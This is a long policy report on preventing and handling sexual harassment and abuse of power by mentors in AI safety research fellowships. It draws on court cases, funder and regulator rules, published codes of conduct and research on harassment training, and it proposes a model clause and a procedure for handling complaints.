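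In Sabatini's lawsuit against Knouse, a jury decided on 16 October 2026 that she had defamed him and interfered with his career, and awarded him $6 million. It rejected her counterclaims, which had included sexual harassment and retaliation, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Scientist David Sabatini Wins $6 Million* (2026). Knouse is challenging the verdict, and WRGA's *Ex-MIT professor wins $6M after sex claims wrecked career* (2026), a republished Fox News article, says that both sides are preparing appeals. MIT will not restore Sabatini's tenure, according to *MIT refuses to reinstate tenure of world renowned cancer researcher David Sabatini* (2026) in The College Fix, a conservative news site about universities.

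Unless an appeal changes the outcome, the verdict rejects Knouse's account of coercion. It does not settle whether Sabatini followed Whitehead's relationship policy, because someone can break such a policy in a consensual relationship. Programs can learn from this to keep the two questions separate. A program can often establish from dates and messages whether a mentor disclosed a relationship, and act on that alone. Deciding whether he coerced anyone is much harder, and a program that has found only a breach of a disclosure rule should not imply that it has decided this too.

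The two sides also disagreed about whether Sabatini held power over Knouse. His lawyer, Lisa Arrowood, argued that there was no imbalance because Knouse had her own laboratory, funding and students. Ann Olivarius, a lawyer who specialises in harassment cases and was not described as representing either side, called that argument absurd, given Sabatini's standing and how early Knouse was in her career. A researcher who is formally independent can still depend on a senior person's good opinion. A former fellow with her own grant, for example, may still need a reference from her old mentor, so a disclosure rule that ends on the last day of the program would miss some important cases.

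Knouse's lawyer, Ellen Zucker, warned that people will be less willing to take part in investigations if speaking out can get them sued. Arrowood replied that the verdict should have no effect on anyone who reports truthfully, and said the jury had relied on what Knouse herself wrote at the time. Truth is a defence to defamation, but proving it in court can take years, and few fellows could pay a lawyer for that long out of their stipend. A program could offer to cover the legal costs of anyone who makes an honest report to it. It should also ask both people for their messages early, which protects truthful complainants and anyone falsely accused.

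The dispute also changed Massachusetts law. In May 2026, Wendlandt wrote for the state's highest court that someone harassed in an academic setting can sue the harasser directly. The court assumed that Knouse's allegations were true only to answer this legal question, and the jury later rejected them. Lower courts had allowed such claims only against schools and training programs, according to Hoodline's *Top Mass. Court Says Campus Harassers Can Be Sued Personally* (2026). *Students may sue professors individually for sexual harassment under Massachusetts law*, a legal commentary in Mondaq, says the ruling exposes mentors and fellowship directors to personal liability for damages and legal fees.

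Such a right could matter more to an alignment fellow than to a student, because her mentor's employer may owe her nothing. But the ruling applies in one state, and it concerned a research institute with close ties to a university. A court might not treat an independent fellowship as an academic setting.

### Conferences, where nobody is in charge of everyone

In December 2017 the statistician Kristian Lum described harassment she experienced at academic conferences as a doctoral student at Duke University and later as a junior researcher at Virginia Tech. By then she had left academia and was working for a human rights non-profit, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Data Scientist Helping to Create Ethical Robots* (2018). Her account is relevant to alignment because statistics and machine learning share many researchers and conferences.

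Lum had considered speaking up earlier but doubted that anyone would care. Female graduate students she knew passed down a story about a student who reported a professor for groping her at a party. In the story, a senior woman told the student she would have to get used to it if she wanted to stay in the field.

Lum began to warn colleagues privately after hearing that a man she called S had taken advantage of a junior person who had drunk too much. She wrote that several professors had seen it happen. FlowingData's *Harassement in the statistics field* (2017) quotes her account of one of them, who later complained that he would have to find a delicate way to advise his female students about S or risk losing promising students. Lum did not name S in her essay, and her claims about him are allegations.

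If her account is accurate, this case had several senior witnesses, unlike most complaints, but the witnesses had no obvious person to tell. They and S did not all work for the same employer, and a conference society has little authority over anyone once the meeting ends. The professor's solution would have left the students responsible for avoiding S.

Leek (2017) wrote in *This is a brave post and everyone in statistics should read it* that he and his colleagues believed Lum. He was waiting for the International Society for Bayesian Analysis to respond, and reported that the American Statistical Association was setting up a task force on harassment. Although a society cannot dismiss a professor, it can exclude him from its meetings, prizes and committees.

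This is the academic case that most resembles an alignment program. A fellow may meet her mentor's colleagues at a symposium, a retreat or a party in a shared office, and the people there may work for three or four different organisations. Each event's organiser can solve part of the problem by naming someone to take reports about any attendee, regardless of employer. Program staff also have an advantage over the organisers of a large conference, because they know everyone they have invited and can easily leave someone off the next list.

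### What funders can demand

A university could once find that a professor had harassed a student and not tell the agency that funded his research. In October 2018, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) introduced terms for its grants that required universities to report, within ten business days, any finding of harassment or sexual assault by a grant's lead researchers. They also had to report putting a researcher on leave or restricting his work because of a harassment finding or investigation. After consulting the university, the NSF could ask for a different lead researcher, reduce the grant or end it.

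The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, moved more slowly. It reported that in 2018 it had followed up concerns at more than two dozen institutions, which replaced the lead researchers on NIH grants in 14 cases. By mid-2021 the total since 2018 had passed 70. A 2022 law then strengthened the NIH's powers by requiring institutions to notify it within 30 days if they removed or disciplined a senior researcher on a grant over harassment, bullying, retaliation or hostile working conditions.

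In Britain, Wellcome introduced a policy in 2018 that covered bullying as well as harassment. Its sanctions ranged from a reprimand to the loss of a grant and a ban on applying for new ones. That August, Wellcome withdrew £3.5 million from a cancer geneticist after allegations of bullying at the institute where she worked, and barred her for two years from applying for new grants.

These figures show that funders used their powers, but not whether supervisors behaved better as a result. More removals could mean more misconduct or better reporting. The rules may also give universities a reason to avoid findings that would put large grants at risk, perhaps by letting the professor resign first. The NSF partly addressed this problem by including suspensions and other interim measures in its rules.

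A funder that cancels a professor's grant over misconduct can harm the students it wants to protect, because the grant may pay them. Replacing the lead researcher is usually better for the students. The equivalent in a fellowship is to keep paying the fellows and find them another mentor.

Alignment funders could adopt such terms quickly. Coefficient Giving is so large that a condition in its grants alone would reach much of the field. But a grant to a program may give the funder no power over a mentor who works for an AI company, so the condition would have to require the program to report any finding against a mentor and what it had done for the fellow. The report should go to someone at the funder who does not assess grant applications, since a fellow may fear that her next funder will know her as the person who complained.

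Alignment funders have more reason to be cautious than the NSF does. A biologist who loses one public grant can apply elsewhere, while someone whom Coefficient's staff privately distrust may have few alternatives. Funders should therefore act on findings that the accused person has had a chance to answer, rather than on rumours. This is slower, but a mistake does more harm when funding is so concentrated.

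### England's rules on relationships and silence

England's university regulator, the Office for Students, sets the most detailed obligations. Its rules on harassment and sexual misconduct are a condition of registration, so a university that ignores them risks losing its official status. The regulator introduced the condition on 1 August 2024 and gave universities a year to comply fully, according to the University of Bath's *Upcoming changes relating to the University's approach to combating harassment*.

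The Office for Students' *Condition E6* requires each university to take at least one step that could make a "significant and credible difference" in protecting students from conflicts of interest and abuse of power in relationships with staff. A ban on such relationships automatically qualifies, but a statement that the university disapproves of them is not enough by itself.

The regulator, the Office for Students, originally preferred a register in which staff would declare relationships with students. After a consultation, it decided that a ban would generally be more appropriate and effective. Universities may still choose another approach, but Advance HE, a charity that advises universities, explains that those without a full ban need other measures, such as requiring staff to disclose relationships and keeping a record of them.

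The ban covers only staff with direct academic or other professional responsibility for the student, and it exempts relationships that began before the staff member took on that responsibility. A university that adopts the ban must treat a breach as a disciplinary matter that could lead to dismissal.

A program could copy most of this for its mentors. The condition counts contractors as staff, which is useful for organisations whose supervisors work elsewhere. The exemption for existing relationships fits less well, because a program matches mentors with fellows every few months and can avoid pairing a couple. The definition of a relationship would also cause trouble because it includes "romantic or emotional intimacy". In a community where mentors and fellows are often close friends, people could disagree about whether a friendship counted. A program would do better to ban sexual and romantic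 relationships and have people disclose close friendships.

The condition also forbids universities to use contracts that stop a student from telling anyone about an allegation. This part took effect on 1 September 2024, according to Advance HE. Frances Lorenz secured the same freedom from CEA only because she refused to sign without it, and a 23-year-old fellow without a lawyer might not think to ask. Programs can adopt this rule unchanged, and it constrains only those that want to pay for someone's silence. A program can still keep a complaint confidential itself, as long as it lets the person who complained talk about it.

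The condition also usefully requires a university to act on any "incident", which includes any situation where the university could reasonably suspect misconduct, even if nobody has complained. By that standard, the document that CEA's leaders received about Lorenz would have counted as an incident on the day it arrived. Universities must also investigate fairly, use trained investigators, and tell the people directly affected what was decided and why.

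The condition applies to registered universities and colleges, so an independent fellowship in London does not have to follow it. But some fellows are doctoral students on leave. Under the regulator's guidance, a university should be able to support a student who experiences harassment outside its control, even when it has little influence over the person responsible. A fellow enrolled at an English university could therefore ask for its help during a summer at MATS, though the university could take no action against her mentor.

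It is too early to know whether the condition has reduced misconduct. Formal reports may rise first, as they did when Durham made reporting easier.

### Tolerance and compliance

The universities in these cases and CEA all had policies against harassment. In its 2018 report, the National Academies concluded that such policies do not prevent harassment if they are meant mainly to satisfy the law and protect the institution from lawsuits. Whether people believe their organisation tolerates harassment is a much better predictor of it. Willness's 2007 review, which pooled 41 studies with almost 70,000 respondents, also found that an organisation's climate was among the strongest predictors of harassment.

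Researchers usually measure perceived tolerance of harassment by describing an invented incident and asking whether a complaint would be risky for the person who made it, whether anyone would take it seriously, and whether the harasser would face a real penalty. Whatever its handbook contains, an organisation scores as highly tolerant if most people expect a complaint to be risky and pointless.

The link between tolerance and harassment does not prove that tolerance causes harassment. Someone whose complaint led to no action will naturally describe her employer as tolerant, so harassment may cause some of the perceived tolerance. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the views of colleagues who have not been harassed, but those colleagues may have heard what happened. Tolerance still plausibly causes some harassment, because a person who expects no consequences has less reason to stop.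 Ott's and Marcy's colleagues could see how long the two men went without consequences.

This finding probably applies to fellowships, although nobody seems to have tested it in one. A new fellow hasn't seen how the program treats complaints, so she will rely on what alumni and mentors tell her. Mentors often stay for several cohorts and will remember what happened to the last colleague who behaved badly. A program that quietly drops a mentor may protect its next fellows but leave the other mentors thinking nothing happened. It could instead publish a yearly count of complaints and outcomes, grouped over several cohorts if the numbers are small enough to identify someone.

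The same questions about an invented complaint would also work in a program's exit survey. Every fellow can answer them, including those who have never had a problem, without revealing their own experiences. If 80 of 120 fellows expected a complaint about a famous mentor to harm the person who made it, the program would have a serious problem even in a year with no complaints.

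## What do alignment programs' codes of conduct require, and do such rules work?

Alignment programs often don't employ their mentors or enrol their fellows as students. A code of conduct can fill part of this gap because it applies to anyone who agrees to it, whatever their job or legal status.

The gap used to be even wider at MATS. MATS told applicants to an earlier cohort that their stipends would be private grants from another non-profit, AI Safety Support. A fellow who had a problem with her mentor therefore dealt with one organisation that ran the program, a second that paid her and perhaps a third that employed him.

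Many older research fellowships work similarly. MIT's *Postdoctoral Appointments and Fellowships RAP Presentation* states that MIT's research fellows are not employees, that their stipends are not salaries, and that MIT cannot require any services from them. The National Academies' *Visa Options for International Research Associates/Fellows* (2025) describes people on the Academies' programs as guest researchers. Neither the Academies nor the federal laboratories that host them employ them, so they cannot hold employment visas.

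A program can choose a different arrangement. The NASA Hubble Fellowship Program's *Host Institution Employment Policy FAQ* says that some fellows are employed by their host institutions and others receive stipends. The program changed its policy to give all fellows the chance to receive employee benefits.

### What the law may cover

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects people from harassment at work. Its definition of employment includes apprentices and anyone with a contract to do work personally, so calling a stipend a grant does not settle whether a fellow is covered. A tribunal would look at what the fellow had to do for the money. Someone who had to work 40 hours a week on a mentor's project would have a better argument than someone who could research whatever she liked.

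Since October 2024, the Worker Protection (Amendment of Equality Act 2010) Act 2023 has required employers to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of their employees. If an employer did not, a tribunal can raise the employee's compensation by up to 25%. The Employment Rights Act 2025 strengthens the duty to "all reasonable steps". It also makes employers liable when outsiders such as customers harass their staff, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The government scheduled both changes for October 2026. If a fellow counts as her program's employee, a mentor from another organisation might count as an outsider, and the program could be liable if he harasses her.

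If she is not an employee, these duties probably do not protect her, but other laws might. The Equality Act separately forbids harassment by organisations that provide vocational training, and a program that prepares people for research jobs may count as one. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also lets her take legal action against someone who harasses her repeatedly, whoever employs him.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US federal law on discrimination at work, applies to employers with at least 15 employees and mostly protects employees and job applicants. A fellow could argue that her stipend and fixed hours make her an employee, but the program could reply that she does independent research on a grant. Title IX covers education programs that receive federal money, so it may not cover a fellowship that relies on private donations.

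Some fellows still have the support of a university. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, a six-month program in Berkeley that pays $8,400 a month, accepts people on student visas if their university's visa official approves.

California's laws are broader. The Fair Employment and Housing Act forbids harassment even by an employer with one employee, and it protects unpaid interns, volunteers and contractors. The state's Civil Code also lets people sue over sexual harassment in professional relationships outside employment. The code lists teachers and landlords, among others, and extends to "substantially similar" relationships. A mentor resembles a teacher, so a fellow in Berkeley probably has better protection under state law than federal law. These laws mainly address harassment connected to sex or another protected characteristic, so a mentor who humiliates all his fellows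 equally may not break any of these laws.

No court seems to have decided how any of these laws applies to an alignment fellowship. The law is even less clear for a SPAR mentee, because she, her mentor and the program may be in three different countries. A program can still use its code of conduct to promise fellows a minimum of protection, however these laws apply.

### Which programs publish their rules?

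Searches found no public code of conduct from MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp, Constellation, LISA (a shared AI safety office in London) or Lighthaven (an events venue in Berkeley). These organisations may still have rules, since some groups show theirs only to people they have accepted. Apart Lab, for example, asks new members to agree to its guidelines in a seven-page online form and keeps a copy on a members-only wiki.

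When a program keeps its code of conduct private, applicants can't find out what would happen if they complained about a mentor, so they can't compare programs on this as they can on stipends.

Three organisations closer to mentoring do publish rules. Apart Research's *Sexual Misconduct Policy and Complaints Procedure* (2025) covers the non-profit's research sprints and fellowships. AI Safety South Africa's *Code of Conduct*, last updated in March 2026, applies to a volunteer network and its events. *Minor updates to the EA Global Code of Conduct* (Darnell, Harling and Community Health Team, 2026) sets out the current rules for EA Global conferences. PauseAI is a campaign group, not a mentoring program, but its *Sexual Harassment Policy* is a useful comparison because it describes a whole complaints procedure.

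| | Apart Research | AI Safety South Africa | EA Global | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees, contractors, board members, volunteers and affiliates | Everyone in its community or at its events | Everyone at its conferences and related social events | Everyone in its community, at any time or place |
| Does it name mentors? | Not in its list of people covered | No | No | No |
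| Relationships | Managers and board members must disclose certain relationships | No romantic approaches through its channels; elsewhere, consider power first | No romantic use of the event app or scheduled meetings | No rule in this policy |
| Deadline for disclosure | 48 hours | None | None | None |
| Who receives reports | Not known | A community health contact, the executive director or an online form | Contact people at the event | A safeguarding contact or deputy |
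| Route if that person is implicated | The vice-chair, for relationships that involve the board's chair | A named outside contact | None stated | An outside adviser "to be confirmed" |
| Retaliation | Not known | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Sanctions | Not known | From a private conversation to a permanent ban | Warning, removal or exclusion from later events | From a reminder to a permanent ban |
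| Appeal | Not known | To the project director | None stated | To the same outside adviser |

"Not known" does not mean a rule is missing, and Apart's policy includes a complaints procedure that may well cover all of these points. EA Global also gives attendees a longer event guide. The South African rules may have changed since March, because the non-profit that supports the network issued a new code in September. CISAI's *Code of Conduct* (2026) makes CISAI responsible for both organisations' spaces, including the fellowships it runs.

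The big machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have codes of conduct for attendees. AAAI's *Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct* is written for people who work in AI, and AAAI has a separate code for its events. Conference codes give a fellow limited protection, because she may spend a week a year at conferences but several months with her mentor.

### Rules written for equals

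Most of these codes seem to be written for people of roughly equal standing. In its *Policies*, for instance, BlueDot Impact asks course participants to be kind, assume good faith and not sneer. These rules suit a discussion group, where participants can ignore anyone they dislike, but a fellow can't ignore her mentor.

Math Alliance, an American network that mentors mathematics students, is more realistic in its *Code of Conduct* (2022). It asks members to be aware of "stark power differentials between mentors and scholars", and acknowledges that fear of retaliation can make it hard to refuse an advance or report one. Describing that fear does not remove it, but a mentor who has read this passage will find it harder to argue that his fellow would have told him if she was unhappy.

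Rules written for equals can work against a fellow when her mentor follows them. AI Safety South Africa tells members to think carefully about power before starting a romance, and to approach the person outside official programming and not through its messaging channels. Between two volunteers, this keeps the group chat about work. But a mentor could follow the same advice by asking his fellow out over dinner, where she has as much reason to fear refusing as she would in a chat, and no written record of what he asked.

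DSSG's *Code of conduct*, for a data science fellowship, suggests raising a problem directly with the person responsible or with a member of staff. Many people who make an offensive joke would rather hear about it from a colleague than from an investigator, but a fellow whose mentor is about to decide on her endorsement can realistically go only to staff. The code also lets people who feel unfairly accused state their case to staff, which many codes do not.

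Sanctions can be unequal as well. Immersive Fellowships reserves the right to revoke a fellowship and to bar people from its future opportunities. A fellow who is removed could lose her income and perhaps her visa, while a volunteer mentor would keep his salary. The threat of removal will therefore deter fellows more than mentors, unless other programs and the mentor's employer learn why he left.

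Routes for complaints about senior people vary widely. AI Safety South Africa names an independent person for concerns about its core team, who can be reached by email or a booked call. But appeals against sanctions go to the director, who also receives complaints and whose team decides some of the sanctions. PauseAI says that an independent route must always be available, but it has not yet named the adviser who would provide it, so its members currently have no outside contact and no outside appeal.

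An outside contact has to be independent of the program's leaders, which is hard to arrange in alignment. According to MATS, its chief executive co-founded LISA, sits on LISA's board and advises Pivotal, another fellowship. Such connections are normal in a small field and don't indicate wrongdoing, but a London fellow with a complaint about MATS's leaders could not treat someone who reports to LISA's board as independent.

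The *Event Code of Conduct* from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, supplements the university's own code, so the university's rules would still apply to anything CSER's organisers left out. An independent program lacks this protection, so whatever its code leaves out may not be covered at all.

### Apart's 48-hour rule

Apart seems to have published the most detailed policies of any alignment research program. It updated several of them on 17 September 2025, and together they cover more of a fellow's life than an event code does.

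The misconduct policy applies during fellowships and in offices, coworking spaces and online meetings, as well as at conferences, on trips and at social gatherings. It would therefore cover a board member who harassed a fellow at a party after a conference. The policy defines harassment to include comments about someone's body, sexual jokes and repeated requests for dates after a refusal. A single polite invitation is probably not harassment under this definition, even if it comes from someone the fellow cannot easily refuse.

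Apart Research's code for its board (2025) requires members to disclose any romantic or sexual relationship with an employee, which here includes contractors, fellows and regular volunteers. Members must tell the chair within 48 hours, or the vice-chair if the chair is in the relationship. Board members in a relationship with each other must tell the rest of the board, also within 48 hours.

The short deadline makes sense for a fellowship. A board member who started seeing a fellow on a Friday evening would have to report it by Sunday evening, before the next week's decisions about projects or money. If the deadline were a month, a twelve-week program could be a third over before anyone knew he should recuse himself. The rule still needs to define when a relationship begins, because two people may honestly disagree about whether they were together after one dinner.

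The duty also affects the fellow's privacy, because the board member has to disclose to the full board. Several people the fellow may never have met will learn about her private life, and some of them may later influence her career. Apart could protect more of her privacy by telling most of the board only which decisions the member has to stay out of.

For staff, Apart Research (2025) sets the same 48-hour limit on managers who have a relationship with someone in their reporting line. A manager who is already in such a relationship when promoted must disclose it immediately. All employees must disclose relationships that create a real or apparent conflict of interest, and the policy specifically covers hiring, internships and grantmaking. It therefore also applies to researchers who manage no one but may have a say in who gets an internship.

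An outside mentor may count as an affiliate or volunteer under the misconduct policy, which would forbid him to harass a fellow. But a mentor who works at an AI company might not be Apart's employee, manager or board member, and might have no reporting line at Apart, so it is unclear whether he would have to disclose a relationship with the fellow whose project he directs. Adding a sentence that treats every mentor as a manager would settle the question.

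Some of Apart's fellowships accept exceptional high school students. For anyone under 18, Apart Research (2025) requires written permission from a parent, who must receive a description of the mentoring and supervision. Staff must also check labour laws and any legal duties to report abuse in the relevant countries. MATS avoids these problems by admitting only adults.

### Do rules and training change behaviour?

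Nobody seems to have tested whether a code changes how alignment mentors behave. The best evidence on similar measures comes from American companies. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) covers 805 of them from 1971 to 2002, when most were first introducing complaint procedures and training.

The two sociologists could not measure harassment directly, and complaints can rise simply because more people report it, so they looked at the share of managers who were women. Harassment often causes women to leave, so if a program reduces harassment, that share should rise after a company adopts it.

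They surveyed the companies in 2002 about when they had adopted each measure, and combined the answers with the government's yearly figures on the sex and race of each company's managers. They then compared each workplace before and after it adopted a measure, controlling for its other policies, its workforce and local trends. Only 18% of the yearly observations came from workplaces with all three measures, so they could separate the measures' effects.

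Training for managers had the best results. It usually treats managers as victims' allies, teaching them to notice early signs of harassment, step in, and help people use the complaints procedure. The share of white, black and Asian-American women in management rose afterwards. In workplaces with very few female managers, white women's share of management jobs rose by an estimated 16% in relative terms, which would take a 5% share to about 5.8%. For black, Hispanic and Asian-American women, the gains were 14% to 16%, but only where women already held more than 37.5% of management jobs.

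Training for ordinary employees did worse. The share of white women in management fell afterwards, and no group of women gained. This training typically lists forbidden behaviour and penalties, which treats the men attending as suspects. Dobbin and Kalev cite laboratory experiments in which men already inclined to harass became more so after such training.

The results for formal grievance procedures should worry programs most. On average, the share of Asian-American women fell after companies introduced these procedures, with no clear change for the other groups. But where women held fewer than 6.7% of management jobs, the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women all fell. Where women held the most management jobs, the share of Hispanic women rose and the declines for black and Asian-American women disappeared. Dobbin and Kalev attribute this difference to female managers being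 more likely to believe complaints. The procedures worked no better in companies that had also trained their managers or employees.

These findings have several weaknesses as a guide for a fellowship:

- The share of women in management also depends on hiring, promotion and family policies. The controls deal with some of this, but the measure misses harassment of men and of women too junior to become managers.
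- Companies chose when to act. If some introduced a grievance procedure because women were already leaving, it could look harmful even if it helped.
- The data end in 2002 and come mostly from workplaces with more than 100 staff. A twelve-week program has no managers to promote, and its mentors may all have other employers.

A complaints procedure can make things worse if it exposes people who complain and then does little for them. Even so, having no procedure is not better, because a fellow would then have to rely on whichever staff member she happened to trust, and many fellows would trust none.

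The case for training mentors is stronger, though still indirect. Mentors have much in common with managers, and they may notice when a colleague's fellow stops speaking in meetings. In a one-hour session before each cohort, mentors could work through a few cases and learn whom to contact. For a program with 100 mentors, this would take about 100 hours of senior researchers' time, less than they spend with their fellows in a week.

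### Bystanders, ombuds offices and written agreements

Dobbin and Kalev suggest giving everyone bystander training, which teaches people to step in when they see mistreatment. They cite an analysis of campus studies in which trained students felt more able to intervene and helped others more often. In another study, Army trainees were more likely to report four months later that they had intervened to stop sexual assault or stalking. These studies show that trained people step in more often, mostly by their own account, but they don't show that harassment fell.

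A fellow who sees a mentor humiliate another fellow may need a reference from that mentor, so the training would have to include safe ways to help, such as checking on the person afterwards or telling an outside contact. Other mentors are better placed to object openly because they have less to lose.

Some organisations have an ombudsperson, an independent official who hears concerns in confidence and talks through the options. The EEOC recommended this in 2016. Talking to an ombudsperson could suit a fellow who is unsure what to call her mentor's behaviour and isn't ready to name him. Dobbin and Kalev also recommend having one, but they did not test the idea, and there is little direct evidence that it reduces harassment.

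The title of ombudsperson does not guarantee confidentiality. At SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, the ombudsperson sits on the committee that reviews complaints during the summer session and decides what to do about them. This may improve the committee's decisions, but a fellow might hesitate to talk through a problem with someone who could later judge her case, so a program should keep the two roles separate.

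Written mentoring agreements take little effort to set up, but the evidence for them is no better. STEP-UP's *Mentoring scheme code of conduct* (2025) requires every mentor and mentee on this British scheme to accept a common code when they join, and each pair to sign a separate agreement about expectations at their first meeting. Staff can reassign or remove people who break the code, or report them to their institution, but they do not mediate disagreements. An agreement is unlikely to stop a mentor who wants to mistreat someone. It should help more with ordinary misunderstandings, and it gives the program written grounds for removing a mentor it does not employ.

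Leaders may matter more than any of these measures. In a study of the US armed forces that Dobbin and Kalev describe, women who thought their leaders were making an honest effort to stop harassment found training and complaint handling more effective, and they reported less harassment. Some of them may have judged their leaders by how little harassment they saw, so the study does not prove that good leaders caused the difference. But the finding fits what happened at CEA, where a written policy did little for Frances Lorenz when managers failed to use it.

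### The case for light rules

Some programs have very few staff. AI Safety Camp, which brings people together in research teams, ran its ninth round with 159 participants and two staff members, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Its fundraising had covered only one more round. Two people who also have to plan the projects and raise the money cannot run an investigation like EV's. If they promise one in their code of conduct, a participant may take risks because she trusts a procedure that does not exist.

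People are also more likely to read short codes, and a few precise rules may work better than a page of values. EA Global's organisers deliberately keep their code brief and put examples in the event guide. Their ban on using the event app for romantic purposes is easy to understand and to check afterwards. But a strict rule against something most people in a community do may have little effect, because nobody will report a breach that everyone considers normal.

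These are good reasons to keep a code short, but not to leave out mentors or an outside contact. Programs can borrow a contact person or a few paragraphs from another group with almost no effort. The *Code of Conduct* of EA DC, a local group in Washington, DC, refers members who want to discuss a concern about the group to the community health coordinator of EA's New York group. AI Safety South Africa says it drew on the codes of other EA groups.

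A small program is also unlikely to receive many complaints. If 5% of AI Safety Camp's 159 participants were mistreated, that would be about eight people. The staff would expect about one complaint per round if one in ten of them reported it, and only four if half did. Two staff members could not investigate four cases well, but they could agree in advance with an outside lawyer or a larger program on who would investigate them.

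Light rules are most reasonable for people with similar standing. EA DC bans all romantic or sexual messages in the spaces it manages, which some members may find excessive between adults who could stop talking to each other. A mentoring program can have strict rules about relationships between fellows and mentors and lighter ones about relationships among fellows. If Lorenz and her colleagues persuade funders to demand minimum standards, small programs will need rules at least this strict anyway.

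### A model clause for mentors and fellows

The clause below assumes a program whose mentors mostly work elsewhere. The text in italics is the rule, and the reasons follow it.

*A mentor is anyone who supervises a fellow's research or advises on their extension, whoever employs them. Mentors sign this clause before the program assigns them a fellow.* An outside mentor can no longer argue that the clause doesn't cover him because he is neither an employee nor a manager. Because he signed it, the program can also end his role for breaking it without first having to establish whether employment law applies.

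*A mentor must not propose or begin a romantic or sexual relationship with a fellow they supervise, from the day of matching until six months after supervision ends. Supervision includes any extension. No mentor or staff member may have such a relationship with a fellow under 18.* The word "propose" covers invitations that never lead to a relationship. Six months is a compromise, because a longer ban would be harder to justify and probably harder to enforce. Programs that admit only adults can drop the sentence about fellows under 18.

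*A mentor who has or has had such a relationship with an applicant tells the program before matching, and the program does not pair the two.* If the program finds out only in week six, someone has to give up a project.

*Any other mentor, staff member or board member who begins a relationship with a fellow tells the program's contact person within 48 hours and takes no part in decisions about the fellow. The contact person tells others only what they need to know to keep those decisions separate.* Apart's 48-hour deadline works well here. Disclosure is enough because these people do not supervise the fellow. The limit on sharing protects the fellow, who may not want the whole board to know whom she is dating.

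*The fellow breaks no rule by accepting or refusing an invitation. If a mentor has to step aside, the fellow keeps their place, stipend and housing, and the program finds another supervisor and someone else to assess the extension.* These promises give a fellow less reason to hide a relationship that has become abusive. A program that promises another assessor also has to find one in advance.

*Nobody may penalise a person for refusing an invitation, making an honest report or helping someone else to report. Penalties include a dishonest reference and exclusion from meetings or projects.* PauseAI and Immersive Fellowships both forbid retaliation. The rule gives examples of penalties because most of the harm mentors do is informal, and they might not think of a cold reference as a penalty. Protecting people who help with a report makes it safer for another fellow or mentor to speak up.

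*Reports go to [name] or to [outside name], who has no other role in the program and does not work for, fund or advise it.* The program should fill in both names before it publishes the clause, because a fellow who wants to complain about the director cannot wait for the program to appoint an outside contact.

*A mentor who breaks this clause stops supervising the fellow and may lose the right to mentor in later cohorts. The mentor may appeal to someone who did not make the decision.* Changing the supervisor protects the fellow immediately, and a ban would protect future fellows. The appeal matters because the first decision may be wrong, and losing a mentoring role can damage a mentor's reputation in a small field.

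## How should a program handle a complaint about a mentor?

A clause like this protects a fellow only if somebody applies it when she complains. In an invented case, a fellow in week five of a twelve-week program tells her research manager that her mentor has asked her out three times, twice by message and once after a team dinner. She refused each time. Since the last refusal, he has cancelled two meetings and stopped commenting on her drafts. In week ten he will decide whether to endorse her extension. He works for an AI company, supervises two other fellows, and signed the clause before the program began.

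### What can the research manager promise?

Before the fellow gives any details, the research manager should tell her who else may have to know. Research managers also work with the mentor and, according to a MATS job advert, report mainly to the research director, so they might be unable to keep a promise of complete secrecy. Another MATS advert, for a community manager on its community health team, lists mediation among the tasks. A community manager probably works less closely with mentors and may be easier to confide in.

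A program can also offer a separate person to talk to in confidence. The *Collegiality Statement* of MSRI, the mathematics institute now called SLMath, warns that staff sometimes have to act on a concern against the wishes of the person who raised it. The institute also has an ombudsperson outside its management who, according to SLMath, can keep a report private unless somebody is in imminent physical danger.

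The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) lets a person ask the caseworker to hide her identity even from colleagues, to give the accused only a summary, or to do nothing unless someone else complains. The team warns that greater secrecy limits what it can do. The policy also lists exceptions to confidentiality, including serious danger, legal demands, and some complaints about people who worked or volunteered for Effective Ventures. Anyone unsure whether the last exception applied could send an assistant the person's name among decoys and learn whether he worked there. A program could more simply let the fellow describe a hypothetical mentor first.

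Acas, the public body that advises British employers and workers on disputes, tells managers not to warn someone that a complaint could be long and difficult or ask if they are sure. Either remark can sound like advice to drop the complaint. But the fellow needs to know how long the process will take, and the research manager can give her a timetable without suggesting what she should do.

A mentee may want a mentor's advances to stop without him learning that she spoke. Some universities let staff break confidentiality in such cases for the good of the community. Wise explained in a 2022 account of the Community Health team's work, parts of which are now out of date, that she did not do this because it might solve one problem, but that person and others would then tell her less about later ones. One participant in the forum discussion *Brainstorming ways to make EA safer and more inclusive*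 wanted to respect every request for confidentiality, including from a victim who thought the accused person's work too important to disrupt. Someone replied that this could let the accused person continue the misconduct, and that a person still coming to terms with an incident may not be ready to judge the consequences.

A program has more responsibility than Wise had, because it chose this mentor and matched him with three fellows. It still seems right to keep the fellow's secret unless someone is in danger, since fellows who hear that research managers pass things on will stop telling them anything. Meanwhile, the program could act without identifying her by asking every fellow in the cohort about their mentor, or by having a second assessor review all the endorsements in the stream. With only three fellows in the stream, the mentor may still guess who complained, and the program should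 tell her that before she decides what to do.

She could also ask the program to wait. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *Reporting and Consulting Mechanisms* lets trainees delay the review of a report. A delay would suit a fellow who wants her extension settled first, but her mentor would keep supervising her in the meantime. In this case, she agrees to let the program use her name after it promises her another assessor.

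### A quiet word, mediation or an investigation?

The fastest option is for a program director to tell the mentor privately to stop. Wise (2021), in *Mediation for bullying, sexual harassment and other community problems*, cites a list of what complainants often want, drawn from an ombudsperson's decades of work at MIT. It starts with the harassment stopping and things going back to normal. Many also do not want to get the other person into trouble. Wise had seen people in EA change their behaviour after hearing, for example, that they stood too close to colleagues.

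Just talking to the mentor might be enough after one awkward invitation, but this mentor has been refused three times, and his fellow's project has suffered since. If the director only talks to him, the program will have no finding to rely on when it chooses next year's mentors. Acas advises employers that a serious complaint may need a formal procedure, and that they can consider disciplinary action even if the person harassed does not want to make a formal complaint.

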